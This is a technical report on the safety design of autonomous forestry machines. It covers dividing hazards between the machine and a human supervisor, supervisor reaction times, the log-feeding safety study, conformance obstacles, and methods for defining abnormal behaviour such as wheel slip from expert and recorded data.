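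No forestry standard sets out a procedure for dividing hazards between the machine and the supervisor. The procedure below combines the general method of machine risk assessment with ideas from Marea de Koning's *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (2025), which summarises four years of doctoral research at Tampere University in Finland.

### The procedure

1. Divide the job into tasks, such as driving with a full load, and list the hazards of each task.
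2. Remove or reduce hazards through design, for example with a lower speed or a shorter crane reach.
3. For each remaining hazard, estimate how serious the injury could be and how much time passes between the first noticeable sign and the moment when nothing can prevent the harm.
4. Ask whether the machine can detect the hazard with the sensors it has, in the weather and terrain where it will work.
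5. Ask whether the machine can respond safely in the available time.
6. If the answer to either question is no, check whether a supervisor could notice the hazard and stop the machine in time.
7. If the supervisor could not, change the machine, the task or the operating limits, or keep a driver for that task.

*An approach for the assessment of safety risks* (Tiusanen, 2014) uses the ISO 12100 definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. A log hanging from a crane is a hazard the whole time it hangs there, and the hazardous event is the log slipping out of the grapple. The list needs both because the available time can only be counted from the start of an event.

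Tiusanen tried out a risk assessment method on three systems for transporting ore in mines and one for handling containers. In the first mining case, the analysis started with the whole transport system, went on to its operations and functions, and finished with the onboard control system. The analysis of a forwarder needs to cover the same levels, because a team would find hazards such as a walker on the trail, a badly planned crane movement and a programming error at different stages.

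The method used to search for hazards also affects which ones end up on the list. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* compares four methods for remote-controlled and autonomous mining. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, one of the traditional methods, analysts start with a component and work out how it could fail. They could easily miss an error like the one in AORO's software, which placed two logs about 70 cm from their true positions, because no component had broken. In system-theoretic process analysis, they start with a command such as "stop the crane" and work out when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it or give it late. This method is therefore better suited to work that a person and a machine share.

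Safety rules for manned machines are another good source, because many of them give the driver a job that nobody will do in autonomous mode. New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, says that workers on foot must contact the operator of a felling machine before they approach it. Before giving permission, the operator has to stop the task, lower any raised implements, lock out the hydraulics and apply the brakes. The manufacturer of a driverless machine has to assign each of these actions to the machine or to the supervisor. The same guidance covers chain shot, in which a piece of broken saw chain flies off too fast for anyone to react, so protection has to come from guards, strong cab windows and distance.

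For the hazards that remain, the supervisor is a realistic safeguard only if

*time to notice + time to decide and act + signal delay + stopping time < available time*.

*CUSP* (2026), a paper on alarms for off-road driving, points out that people recognise a hazard before they intervene, so the recorded intervention lags recognition by at least the time they take to decide. A log of stop commands therefore shows when supervisors acted but not when they first saw the danger. To measure both times, a manufacturer would need trials in which supervisors also mark when they first judge it unsafe to continue.

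The more severe the possible injury, the more spare time the supervisor should have. If a supervisor notices two seconds late that the grapple has missed a log, the contractor loses a little production, but the same delay could be fatal if a log is swinging towards somebody.

KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, applies the principle that technical measures take precedence over organisational ones. Relying on a supervisor's attention is closer to an organisational measure, so the supervisor comes after the machine in the procedure.

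### Levels of controllability

Risk assessments for road vehicles already rate controllability, or how well the driver or other road users can avoid harm when something goes wrong. Good controllability lowers the demands on the vehicle, but a vehicle without a driver loses much of that benefit. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that shields roadworks. Its engineers limited the steering angle in automated operation so that other road users could react more appropriately. This lowered the rating of one safety goal from D, the strictest of four, to B. However, the steering limit itself then received a D rating, so the strict requirement had moved to a different part of the vehicle.

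De Koning redefines controllability for off-road machines as the machine's ability to prevent harm through its own timely reactions and the supervisor's event-based intervention. "Event-based" means that the supervisor acts when something happens and does not steer continuously. The method has five levels of controllability, which guide the design and testing of the machine so that it allows for the supervisor's mental limits. Two inputs determine the level:

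- Machine awareness of the hazard is how well the machine perceives the risk. It ranges from full awareness to complete unawareness.
- Degree of decision making is how well the machine can respond, judged in relation to human reaction times.

De Koning's summary explains the inputs but does not define each of the five levels. Combining the extremes of the two inputs gives four simple cases, which are enough for a first allocation. The table is an illustration, not de Koning's own scale.

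| Can the machine detect the hazard? | Can it respond in time? | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The machine responds and informs the supervisor |
| Yes | No | The machine warns the supervisor, who decides what to do if there is time |
| No | Yes, once somebody triggers the response | The supervisor has to notice the hazard and press stop |
| No | No | The supervisor has to notice the hazard and also find a way out, so autonomous mode is rarely acceptable |

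The third case is the easiest to mistake for a safe one. The machine may have excellent brakes and a reliable stop button, but neither helps until somebody notices the danger, and no alert will prompt them to look.

### A slow hazard and a fast one

A loaded forwarder can sink into soft ground or roll over. The hazards are related, because a machine that sinks on one side starts to lean, but they leave very different amounts of time to respond. The times in the table are assumptions for illustration.

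| | Sinking into soft ground | Rolling over |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Wheels slip and ruts deepen | Tilt increases quickly |
| Available time | 60 seconds | 1 second |
| Time a supervisor needs, including the stop | 12 seconds after an alert | At least 2 seconds, even if already watching |
| Machine awareness | Partial: it can measure slip but not how soft the ground is ahead | High, if it has a working tilt sensor |
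| Decision making | It can stop but may not know how to get out | It has to act without waiting for a person |
| Allocation | The machine stops and the supervisor chooses what to do next | The machine handles it alone |

The machine should detect soft ground and stop by itself, even when there is a minute to spare, because it can measure wheel slip continuously and a person looking after several machines cannot. The supervisor is more useful after the machine stops, when somebody has to decide whether to reverse, unload some logs or send for help.

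People usually have no time to get clear in a rollover, according to *Rollover* in the International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia. The entry also describes an early automatic remedy for tractors, a mercury switch that cut off the engine when it sensed sideways movement, but the switch was too slow for the forces involved. Automatic responses can therefore be too slow as well, and a forwarder that reacts only when it has begun to tip may already be too late.

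The best protection is to act earlier, while the hazard is still developing slowly. The machine can reject a route that exceeds its slope limit, slow down as its tilt increases and keep the crane low. The supervisor can check the route before the machine sets off, when there are minutes to decide instead of less than a second. Many fast hazards in forestry have a slow stage like this, and a person can usually contribute most during it.

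### The log-feeding study

*Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo, 2025) examines how work is divided between machine and supervisor during log feeding on a cut-to-length harvester. Rollers in the harvester head pull the stem through so that somebody can inspect it for features that affect where to cut, such as rot and bends. Automating the inspection would require sensors that can judge the quality of the wood. For now the supervisor plays a crucial part in it and has to be in the cab, even if the feeding itself is automatic.

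The supervisor sits in the cab, close to a heavy, fast-moving stem, so the machine could injure the person who is supposed to intervene. De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo found that requiring the supervisor to be in the cab increases both the risk reduction the machine has to achieve and the demands on intervention.

They propose a safety reasoning module, a program that assesses risk while the machine is working and coordinates the response. It differs from a safety function, which gives a fixed response to a defined trigger. De Koning gives the example of a light curtain, which stops a machine as soon as something breaks the beam. The reasoning module would use sensor data and AI or written rules to decide which safety measures are needed and when, and the safety functions would carry them out.

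On a harvester, a fixed safety function might stop the feed rollers whenever the cab door opens. A reasoning module could also track the speed and direction of the stem, slow the rollers as the risk to the cab increases, and stop them if that is not enough. It could also account for cases where an immediate stop is not safest, such as when the saw is halfway through a standing trunk and stopping would leave a tree that may fall at any time.

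*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) shows how the reasoning could work, using a similar program for road vehicles. The program first identifies the vehicle's current operating situation, then checks for the hazards linked to that situation. If it finds one, a recovery program takes over until the vehicle is safe. Either way, the cycle then starts again. Such a program can only check hazards that somebody has already linked to a situation, so it still depends on a good hazard list.

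For log feeding, the module must reduce the risk sufficiently, conform to machine safety standards, keep the machine in a safe operating state and preserve the supervisor's ability to intervene. According to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025), the module should stop the process within half a second if it detects danger.

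Suppose the rollers feed a stem at 4 metres per second, and the half-second limit covers everything from the first sensor reading to standstill. If sensing, computing and switching the valves take 0.3 seconds, the stem moves 1.2 m before it begins to slow down. Steady braking over the remaining 0.2 seconds adds 0.4 m, for a total of 1.6 m. Each second spent waiting for a person to react would add 4 m.

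De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo concluded that existing hardware and software constrain such a module, and that the desired risk reduction may not be feasible for log feeding. The time limit is probably part of the reason. The sensors have to recognise danger among moving branches and flying bark, and the whole chain, including the software, has to be reliable enough to count as protection. Safety standards are a further obstacle. According to Tampere University, many do not account for how hard it is for a person to step in when a situation changes quickly.

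A more sensitive module might not solve the problem. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) examines road vehicles with a main control channel and a separate safety channel that monitors it. The safety channel can deal with hardware faults in the main channel, but it is less clear whether it can make up for poor perception. Giving the safety channel simpler and more cautious sensing might help, but false detections could then create new hazards. In log feeding, frequent false stops would also give the supervisor reason to distrust the module or want it switched off.

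The study evaluates a design, and the researchers still have to build the module to find out whether it is useful. The negative result also comes from a particularly difficult case, in which the process is fast and a person is close by. If a camera could show the stem clearly enough for someone to inspect it remotely, the machine would no longer have to protect a supervisor in the cab, but it would still have to protect anyone else nearby.

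### Six obstacles to showing that a machine is safe

A machine that handles a hazard well is of limited use if its manufacturer cannot prove that it does. De Koning and Ghabcheloo (2023), in *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery*, identified six areas in which such machines struggle to conform to EU safety rules. The paper studied the old Machinery Directive, but de Koning still listed the same six areas in 2025. The explanations and examples in the table apply these areas to forestry.

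| Area | Why it is a problem | Forestry example |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time failures | Something goes wrong during work that the designers did not plan for | Mud gradually covers a laser scanner that still passes its electrical self-test |
| Algorithmic failures | The program runs as written but gives a wrong result | AORO's software detected a log but placed it 74 cm from its true position |
| Complex architecture | So many programs and computers interact that it is hard to trace a safety response from start to finish | A signal to stop for a person passes through the same program that plans the crane's movements |
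| Data-driven behaviour | Training examples define what the machine does, so there is no complete written specification to test against | A detector trained on photographs of birch logs meets spruce logs covered in snow |
| Integration quality | Parts that work well separately perform worse together | AORO's average error was about 30 cm in the full task, far above the 8 cm its crane achieved alone |
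| Limits of formal verification | A mathematical proof applies to a model of the machine, which leaves out much of the real world | A proof that the crane never moves while the forwarder is driving does not cover a parked forwarder sliding on ice |

AORO's separate emergency stop is a simple answer to complex architecture, because an engineer can check it without understanding the rest of the software. Better testing of complete machines would reveal many integration problems. Data-driven behaviour is harder to deal with, since no number of test photographs can cover every combination of species, light and weather. These problems tend to grow with the software. In *An exploratory study of software engineering in heavy-duty mobile machine automation*, Ahonen, de Koning and colleagues (2023) report that software for these machines is increasing in both amount and complexity.

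*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) compared the hazards that a formal model identified for factory robots with those found in a more detailed simulation. In the more complex of two scenarios, the methods agreed in 44 cases, while the formal model missed 11 hazards that appeared in the simulation and raised 39 false alarms. In one simulated hazard, a worker bending over a workpiece accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. A logging site is less orderly than a factory cell, so a formal model of a forwarder would probably leave out even more.

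Existing safety standards offer limited help with these problems, and *Hybrid Safety Framework for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (2025) reports the same for mining, construction and farming vehicles. *Lagstiftningen som reglerar autonoma transporter i terräng* (2024), from the Swedish forestry research institute Skogforsk, reports that developers are still working on systems robust and safe enough for varied forest environments, obstacles and weather.

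Assigning a hazard to the supervisor helps only if the supervisor really is a safeguard against it. These obstacles make this tempting, because it is the easiest solution on paper when a manufacturer cannot show that the machine handles the hazard.

### Whether the supervisor counts as a safeguard

One argument against relying on the supervisor is that people's performance can measurably decline when they work with automation. De Koning makes this argument in Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), listing boredom, confusion, too much trust in the machine and losing track of what is happening among the causes. The article calls reliance on human intervention in autonomous machinery "impractical" and concludes that a machine must become able to manage its own behaviour safely. On this view, a manufacturer should not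 relax any requirement for the machine just because someone is supervising it.

On the opposing side, the same 2024 article states that it is practically impossible to anticipate every way a hazard can arise and ensure that the AI handles it safely. A person can recognise that something is wrong without having seen it before, for example when a forwarder approaches a tent that its detection software was never trained to recognise. In a study of workplaces where hazards keep changing, Scharf and colleagues (2001) likewise found that nearly every level of the standard order of protective measures requires workers' active involvement.

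Research on timber harvesting also supports human involvement. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) uses a feller-buncher, a machine that fells trees and gathers them into bunches, as a case study. It argues that keeping a person in the loop helps when knowledge of a complex task is incomplete, and helps ensure a certain level of safety. However, the paper concerns shared autonomy, in which the operator and the program control the machine together, so the operator is already taking part and is better placed to intervene than a supervisor who has been idle for an hour.

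Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, and the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a trade group based in North America, agree that forests and other off-road sites produce surprises, but they draw different conclusions. Fraunhofer's *Pioneering situation aware autonomy and safety* states that unforeseen situations arise frequently off-road, so machines must handle them autonomously and safely. The association stresses human control instead. Its guidance on autonomy states that an operator can take control of a machine at all times, whatever its level of autonomy. This is useful when a forwarder is slowly sinking, but the operator may not have time to take control when it is tipping over.

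By 2025, de Koning was putting more weight on the need for a person. "Automation doesn't remove the risk. It just moves it," de Koning said in the university's article on the log-feeding study, explaining why the concept keeps a human in the loop. De Koning concludes that human oversight remains necessary for now, while the difficulty of monitoring complex automation for long periods remains unsolved (*Marea de Koning*, 2025, Tampere University's announcement of the thesis defence). De Koning's own summary adds that it is still unclear how effective the proposed risk assessment will be in safety design.

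The change from 2024 is mainly one of emphasis, since both years' statements accept that people are unreliable monitors and that machines cannot yet cope with everything. A supervisor can therefore be both necessary and unreliable. Much of the disagreement goes away once a manufacturer separates having a supervisor from taking credit for one, which means accepting a less capable machine because the supervisor is there. Having a supervisor with information and a stop control is sensible on almost any autonomous forestry machine, but taking credit for that person needs evidence for each hazard.

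The amount of credit also depends on whether the machine and the supervisor are likely to fail together. Suppose the machine misses one person in 100 and the supervisor misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, both miss one person in 1,000. But a remote supervisor may be looking through the same camera as the detection software. If fog or branches also hide everyone the software misses from the supervisor, the combined rate is still one in 100, and the supervisor adds no protection.

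A reasonable rule is that the manufacturer should not rely on the supervisor to control fast hazards, such as a rollover or a swinging log. The manufacturer can rely on the supervisor for slow hazards if the machine raises an alert or the supervisor has an independent view, and if trials with real supervisors show that they respond in time. It cannot do so for unforeseen events, because nobody can run a trial of an event they have not thought of. Such events are still the best reason to keep a supervisor, and also a reason to choose a speed and a working area that leave that person enough time to act.

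## Deciding what counts as abnormal behaviour

Once a manufacturer has divided responsibility for hazards between the machine and the supervisor, it has to describe the behaviour that should trigger a response. Most of the research on how to do this is about drones, factories and underwater robots. Forestry research adds interviews with operators and their instructors, and a detailed public record of a forwarder in normal use.

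### Fault, anomaly, hazard and two other problems

Engineers do not use the basic terms consistently. Lopez, Saez and colleagues (2017), in *Categorization of Anomalies in Smart Manufacturing Systems*, point out that "anomaly" covers a wide range of situations that need different solutions. For a forwarder, it helps to distinguish five things.

| Term | Meaning | Forwarder example |
|---|---|---|
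| Fault | A defect in a component, sensor or program that can make the machine fail at its task | A worn seal lets oil leak past the piston in the crane's lift cylinder |
| Anomaly | A measurement or movement that departs from what people expect, harmful or not | The crane takes a detour to a log and picks it up normally |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A log hangs from the grapple over ground where someone could walk |
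| Work outside the operating limits | Work in terrain, weather, loads or traffic for which nobody designed and tested autonomous mode | A forwarder tested on slopes of up to 15 degrees starts to climb one of 20 degrees |
| Poor result from a sound machine | Every part works as intended, but the job turns out badly | The machine puts a spruce log in the pine pile because snow hides the bark |

Each of these can occur without the others. The seal may leak for weeks before anyone can measure a difference, and the forwarder may climb the 20-degree slope without trouble. AORO's failed grabs were poor results from a machine with no reported breakdown.

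Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions*, give an example of a harmless anomaly, in which a robot that has learned to plan its own movements may choose a new path and still arrive in about the same time. They also argue that the surroundings can cause an anomaly when the robot has no fault. Their review includes a farm robot whose laser scanner had trouble when leaves covered it. If a spruce branch covered a forwarder's scanner in the same way, a technician could replace the scanner and find nothing wrong with the old one.

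The word "hazard" can cause trouble when a team borrows methods from the car industry. *The Information Processing Factory* (2019), a paper on computer systems, takes its definition from the road vehicle standard ISO 26262, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction. In machine safety, a hazard doesn't have to involve a malfunction. A team using the car industry's definition would leave the hanging log off its list of hazards as long as the crane worked properly.

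Operating limits correspond to the operational design domain in vehicle engineering. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses this term for the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. A strange reading inside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. If the machine is outside them, it should stop or turn back even if every reading looks normal, because nobody has tested what the readings mean there.

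Any of the five can count as abnormal behaviour if the people responsible decide that it needs a response. They might ignore the detour, book a workshop visit for the seal and stop the crane only if someone comes near the hanging log. They have to decide each case separately, and they need some idea of what is normal to start from.

### Three yardsticks for "normal"

The manufacturer's specification is available before the first machine goes to work. It may give a range for oil pressure, a top speed or a maximum slope, and an engineer can usually explain where each number came from. But specifications leave a lot out. In *RESAM*, Al Islam, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed a method for specifying anomaly detectors and tried it on small drones that run ArduPilot, an open-source flight control program. The ArduPilot documentation often gave no normal range for a measurement, probably because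 the range varies between drone models.

The second yardstick is the statistics of recorded operation. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) defines anomalies as observations that diverge substantially from a defined concept of normality, and distinguishes three types:

- A point anomaly is a single value far from the rest, such as an oil temperature that no other forwarder has ever reached.
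- A contextual anomaly is a value that is strange only in its circumstances, such as high engine power while the machine stands still with its crane parked.
- A collective anomaly is a group of values that look normal one by one, such as 20 crane movements in a row that all end slightly to the left of the log.

Statistics measure how common a behaviour is, not whether it is safe. In *Positive and Negative Work Practices of Forest Machine Operators* (2022), an instructor described operators who drive the forwarder with logs still in the grapple, although a sudden movement can make the grapple drop them. If the recordings contain enough of this, a program that learns from them will treat it as normal.

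Experts can consider the circumstances and likely consequences of a machine's behaviour, and they can recognise a problem that nobody has recorded. However, they often find their judgement hard to explain, they disagree with each other, and they cannot watch every machine all day.

Al Islam and colleagues compared two ways of detecting abnormal vibration in drones. One was the documentation's limit of 30 m/s² along each of a drone's three axes. The other was a neural network trained on 68 flight logs without vibration problems, so that it would react to anything unlike them. The researchers tested both on 46 logs that drone pilots had posted in an online forum, using the forum's diagnoses to decide which logs were anomalous.

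Along one horizontal axis, the documented limit caught only 15% of the anomalies. The network caught all of them, but about a third of its detections were false. Along the vertical axis, the limit caught 79% and the network 95%, with a similar share of false detections. A specification can therefore work well for one measurement and badly for another. The test cannot show how good the experts were, because it used their judgements as the correct answers.

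### A disagreement about wheel slip

Wheel slip shows how the yardsticks can conflict on a forwarder. It compares how fast the wheels are turning with how fast the machine is moving:

*slip = 1 − (ground speed ÷ wheel speed)*

Wheel speed here means the speed of the tyre's outer edge. If wheel speed is 0.63 m/s and the forwarder moves at 0.49 m/s, slip is about 22%. The table compares two situations. The slip values, specification and statistics are assumed for illustration.

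| Yardstick | Full load, wet uphill trail, 22% slip | No load, dry level gravel, 12% slip |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: slip of up to 30% | Normal | Normal |
| Statistics: 99% of all recorded readings are below 20% | Abnormal | Normal |
| Experienced operator | Normal for this load and ground | Abnormal, because the wheels should grip |
| Forester | Abnormal if the wheels are cutting ruts | Normal |

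The operator has good reason to be suspicious of the machine's behaviour on gravel. The wheels may really be slipping, but a sensor may also be failing, or someone may have entered the wrong tyre size in the computer. The problem does not show in the statistics because they combine all kinds of driving. A model that compared driving on gravel only with other driving on gravel would probably also classify the behaviour as abnormal, provided that it had enough recordings of empty machines on gravel.

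More data would not settle the disagreement on the wet slope, because the operator and the forester may already agree about how much the wheels are slipping and how deep the ruts are. The operator is thinking about whether the machine can get up the hill, while the forester is thinking about the soil. Somebody with authority over the site has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

### Who the experts are

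A manufacturer needs several kinds of expert because each sees a different part of the machine's life. The table is a rough guide.

| Expert | What they notice | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sounds, movements and ground conditions that seem wrong | Slow changes that they have got used to |
| Service technician | Wear, leaks and failures that recur on many machines | What the machine was doing when the problem began |
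| Control engineer | Gaps between the movement the computer ordered and the one the sensors measured | Problems that no sensor measures |
| Forester | Ruts, damaged trees, mixed piles and logs left behind | Faults that have not yet affected the result |
| Safety assessor | Ways in which somebody could get hurt, even when everything works | How often a situation comes up in real work |

Instructors are also useful because they have watched many people do the same job. An operator may know one machine well and assume all others behave like it.

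Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen (2023), in *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection*, note that people's role, age and profession affect how they view a machine. They propose using risk analysis, the safety assessor's main tool, to separate real warnings from noise. A program first finds unusual data, and the risk analysis then helps to rank each finding by its possible impact. They tried this on measurements of seismic tremors and compared the program's findings with those of three established hazard assessment methods. On a forwarder, the same approach would rank a small error in crane position higher when the crane is working near the cab than when it is over an empty clear-cut.

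### Experience-based judgement: the Chalmers interviews

A recent master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology describes how experienced forestry operators judge what they see, though it concerns rotten trees rather than machine faults. Rot lowers the value of the timber, and operators cannot see it until they have cut the tree. They then have to estimate how far up the stem it goes and decide where to make the next cut.

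Dahlin and Högberg (2026), in *Discovering the Future of Rot Detection in Harvesters*, studied ten people: five operators with 10 to 30 years of experience, one operator with half a year, a teacher with 20 years and three forestry students. Six gave individual interviews and four took part in focus groups. The study also used observation and video of operators at work, two of whom wore eye-tracking glasses. Watching people work helped reveal differences between what they said and did, and skills they could not put into words.

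The experts did much of their work by "feeling". Some could sometimes detect rot through the joysticks or from the look of the sawdust. Novices missed signs that the experts noticed, and often phoned more experienced operators for advice. The thesis mentions machine trouble only briefly. Experts could tell from a small noise that something was wrong with the machine, and one said that "mystical errors" take time because the operator has to work out how to solve them.

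The study's interviews and observations are good evidence that experienced operators know things that a manual leaves out. They are weaker evidence that the operators' judgement is accurate, because the study did not measure how often they were right. They also provide little support for letting operators make the final decision on faults, because an operator who can feel rot through a joystick may be no better than a technician at telling a worn pump from a sticking valve.

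Another problem is that a supervisor in a van at the landing has no joystick connected to the saw, and so misses the cue it gives an operator. Dahlin and Högberg considered replacing this cue with a measurement of how efficiently the saw cuts or of vibrations in the harvester head, since rotten wood has a different density. An interviewer who wants to know about faults can similarly find out exactly when the operator felt that something was wrong, then look for a signal that changed at that moment.

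### From interviews to labelled events

Al Islam and colleagues set out 12 steps for turning expert knowledge into something a program can detect. A shorter version for a forwarder could look like this:

1. Interview each kind of expert separately about the failures they have seen and the likely causes.
2. Add failures from manuals, service records and online forums. Swedish operators already discuss such problems on Skogsforum, a forestry website.
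3. Collect recordings of the events, review them with the experts and mark where each event starts and ends.
4. Merge the lists and choose which events are worth detecting.
5. Take each symptom and search again for other possible causes.
6. Write a requirement in the form "When [event] then [named anomaly] shall be detected".
7. Test it on recordings that played no part in writing it.

The forum was worth the effort for drones because it added six types of failure to the list. It also showed why step 5 matters. One pilot was afraid to take off because of warnings about satellite reception, altitude and a gyroscope. The forum's experts traced the problem to the power supply, though none of the warnings were about power. A sudden gap between a drone's intended and actual orientation (its tilt and heading) can indicate a broken propeller, but strong wind or a quick manoeuvre to avoid a collision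 can also cause it. When a forwarder's crane lags behind its planned path, the cause could be a leaking cylinder, an unusually heavy log or a log caught on a stump.

Experts tend to describe abnormal behaviour with words such as "suddenly" and "too much". Al Islam and colleagues kept these words in their first requirements and let the neural network learn the numerical values. The vague wording was still useful for labelling recordings and could later help explain an alarm to a pilot, but it is not precise enough for a rule that stops a machine.

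### Recording and settling disagreement

The drone researchers handled disagreement by reading each forum discussion and considering the final solution and the expertise of the person who gave it. They left out discussions without a clear diagnosis and logs that the experts were unsure about. This is reasonable in a first test, but it removes the hardest cases and probably makes a detector look better than it would be in daily use. A forwarder team should keep disputed recordings and test the detector on them separately.

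Experts should label the recordings independently before they discuss them, so that the most senior person does not sway the rest. The team also has to be careful about how it measures agreement, because two experts can agree on most recordings and still disagree about which ones are abnormal. Suppose an operator and a technician review the same 100 short recordings and each mark ten as abnormal, with only five in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 recordings, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked as abnormal.

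The next step depends on why the experts disagree. If one has seen evidence that the other has not, the team can look for more, for example by opening the cylinder to inspect the seal. If they mean different things by "abnormal", the team needs a clearer definition. If they care about different things, as with the ruts, the person responsible has to choose and write down the reason.

Where somebody could get hurt, the team should keep the cautious label until there is evidence against it. This will cause some unnecessary stops. The team should also record the minority view, because a later breakdown may show that it was right.

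### Why one definition does not fit every machine

A definition of abnormal behaviour that all the experts accept may still fail on another machine. *Analysing the human–machine–forest interaction in cut-to-length harvesters* (Pohjala, 2026) lists working conditions, the operator, work methods, machine specifications and organisation among the factors that affect how long the work takes. In Pohjala's research, marking trees in advance raised cutting productivity by 2.7–2.8% without any change to the harvester.

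Operators can make a much bigger difference. *Positive and Negative Work Practices of Forest Machine Operators*, which draws on interviews with 15 instructors in Norway, Sweden and Germany, cites productivity differences of up to 40% even among experienced operators. The instructors often saw cranes set too fast for the operator, and sometimes too slow. Some operators reached too far with the crane instead of moving the machine. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* likewise notes that operators can perform the same tree-felling task in different ways. Its program compares each operator's actions with a model of optimal work, but a departure from the optimum may only reflect a different style.

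In autonomous mode, the same software moves every crane, so some of this variation should disappear. It can return if engineers define normal work from recordings of human drivers. Supervisors may also judge the machine by their own habits, so one who always kept the crane low may want to stop a machine that lifts it higher for a good reason.

Season and wear also change the baseline. Cold hydraulic oil is thicker, so a crane may move slowly on a January morning and speed up as the oil warms. A used machine may have more play in its joints than a new one and still be fit for work. A single limit for every machine would have to be loose enough to allow the worst normal case, so it would miss real problems on other machines.

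### What a record of normal work contains

In *FORWARD*, Lundbäck, Wallin and colleagues (2025) published data from a large Komatsu forwarder at two logging sites in central Sweden. They knew of no earlier public dataset for a heavy off-road vehicle that steers by bending in the middle, as a forwarder does. The dataset contains 110 hours of readings of the machine's position, speed, tilt, acceleration, fuel consumption and crane rotation, taken five times a second. It also includes video, detailed terrain scans and production files.

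The researchers used video to divide about 18 hours of ordinary work into eight categories. Loading took 7.5 hours and unloading 3.3 hours, while driving during unloading took only about three minutes. A program that looks for rare events could easily flag those three minutes, although nothing was wrong. Spahić reports a similar effect in *Risk-Informed Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Inspection on Subsea Pipelines*, which used data from underwater drones. Many of the anomalies reported there belonged to a class with few examples.

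Lundbäck and colleagues also ran experiments with different loads and speeds, with and without steel tracks on the wheels. For part of the time, they used motion sensors on the wheels to study slip. Baseline vibration varied widely with the conditions. At the same speed setting and with no load, the driver's vibration exposure was 0.85 m/s² in the terrain with tracks and about 0.18 m/s² on a gravel road without them. Doubling the speed setting in the terrain from 20% to 40% raised exposure from 0.32 to 1.35 m/s². A vibration alarm set for the gravel road would go off constantly in the forest.

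Fuel consumption was hard to predict even when the operating conditions were known. A simple model based on speed, slope, load and tracks explained 62% of the variation, with a typical error of almost 5 litres an hour. Tracks seemed to matter more than load. An engineer who found unusually high fuel consumption would therefore have to rule out many ordinary causes before suspecting an engine fault.

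The dataset has important gaps for anyone who wants to define abnormal behaviour:

- Lundbäck and colleagues describe no labels for faults, so a program could learn what ordinary work looks like but not what a failing pump looks like.
- The crane signal covers only the rotation of the crane on its base. A slow lift cylinder or a grapple that does not close would not show up in it.
- The recordings come from September and October, so they do not cover midwinter or the spring thaw.
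- Komatsu's transmission mode setting, which affects engine and driving speed, is missing for reasons of confidentiality. A change in speed could come from a setting that outside researchers cannot see.
- A professional operator drove the machine, so the data show how a person works and not how the machine behaves in autonomous mode.

Lundbäck and colleagues made the dataset for research on terrain, perception and autonomous control, so it contains little information about faults. A manufacturer could use it as a starting point and add recordings from its own machines in all seasons, with repairs and breakdowns marked.

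### How anomalies develop over time

Data from a single moment may not be enough to tell a harmless anomaly from the start of a fault. Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen (2022), in *Enhancing Autonomous Systems’ Awareness*, propose classifying anomalies by how they change over time, to find problems early and reduce false alarms. They developed the idea for unmanned vehicles that inspect underwater pipelines. This report adds the forwarder examples below.

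| Type | Pipeline example | Forwarder example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Marine growth that covers early signs of damage | Mud on a camera | Clean the camera and check what the mud was hiding |
| Reappearing | Seasonal changes in the sea | A slow crane on cold mornings | Compare it with earlier cold mornings |
| Expanding | Spreading damage to the pipe | A crane that sinks a little faster each week | Plan a repair before it reaches a dangerous level |

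The classification is conceptual and was demonstrated with a pipeline case study. It should transfer reasonably well to forestry, where seasonal changes and slow wear are common. The frequent type probably deserves more suspicion than it gets, because people stop paying attention to an alert they see every day.

Sensor errors also develop in different ways. *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021) focuses on sudden jumps, constant errors and gradual drift. A forwarder's tilt sensor might jump by ten degrees between two readings, read two degrees too high after a repair, or drift over several months. A constant error is particularly hard to detect statistically if it was already there when the engineers recorded normal operation. Simula's *UncerTax*, a classification of uncertainty in robotics, separates short-term problems such as lost satellite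 reception from long-term ones such as sensor drift.

A problem that goes away by itself can still be a warning. *The Information Processing Factory* describes how ageing hardware shows more errors and intermittent faults shortly before it fails permanently. If a forwarder's sensor drops out for a second and recovers, the machine should at least count the event. One dropout in a month may be harmless, but five in a day would be a reason to check the cable.

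Gradual changes are easy to miss if the baseline keeps updating. Suppose a crane movement takes 1% longer each week and the software compares each week only with the previous one. The software never finds a difference of more than 1%, but after 26 weeks the movement takes about 30% longer. Engineers can avoid this by also keeping a fixed reference from when the machine was new or last serviced.

### A worked definition for wheel slip

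The following definition covers one function, autonomous driving along a trail with a full load. The numbers and the disagreement are illustrative assumptions that a real manufacturer would have to test.

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Event | Sustained wheel slip |
| Signal | Slip calculated from wheel rotation and ground speed |
| Context | Full load, steel tracks on the wheels, a trail made by the harvester, a slope within the operating limits, and a wheel speed of at least 0.2 m/s |
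| Limit | More than 25% for 3 seconds |
| Response | The machine stops, applies its brakes and sends the supervisor an alert with a camera picture. It does not try again until the supervisor has chosen what to do |
| Other causes to check | Ice, a loose track, a faulty wheel sensor, a wrong ground speed |
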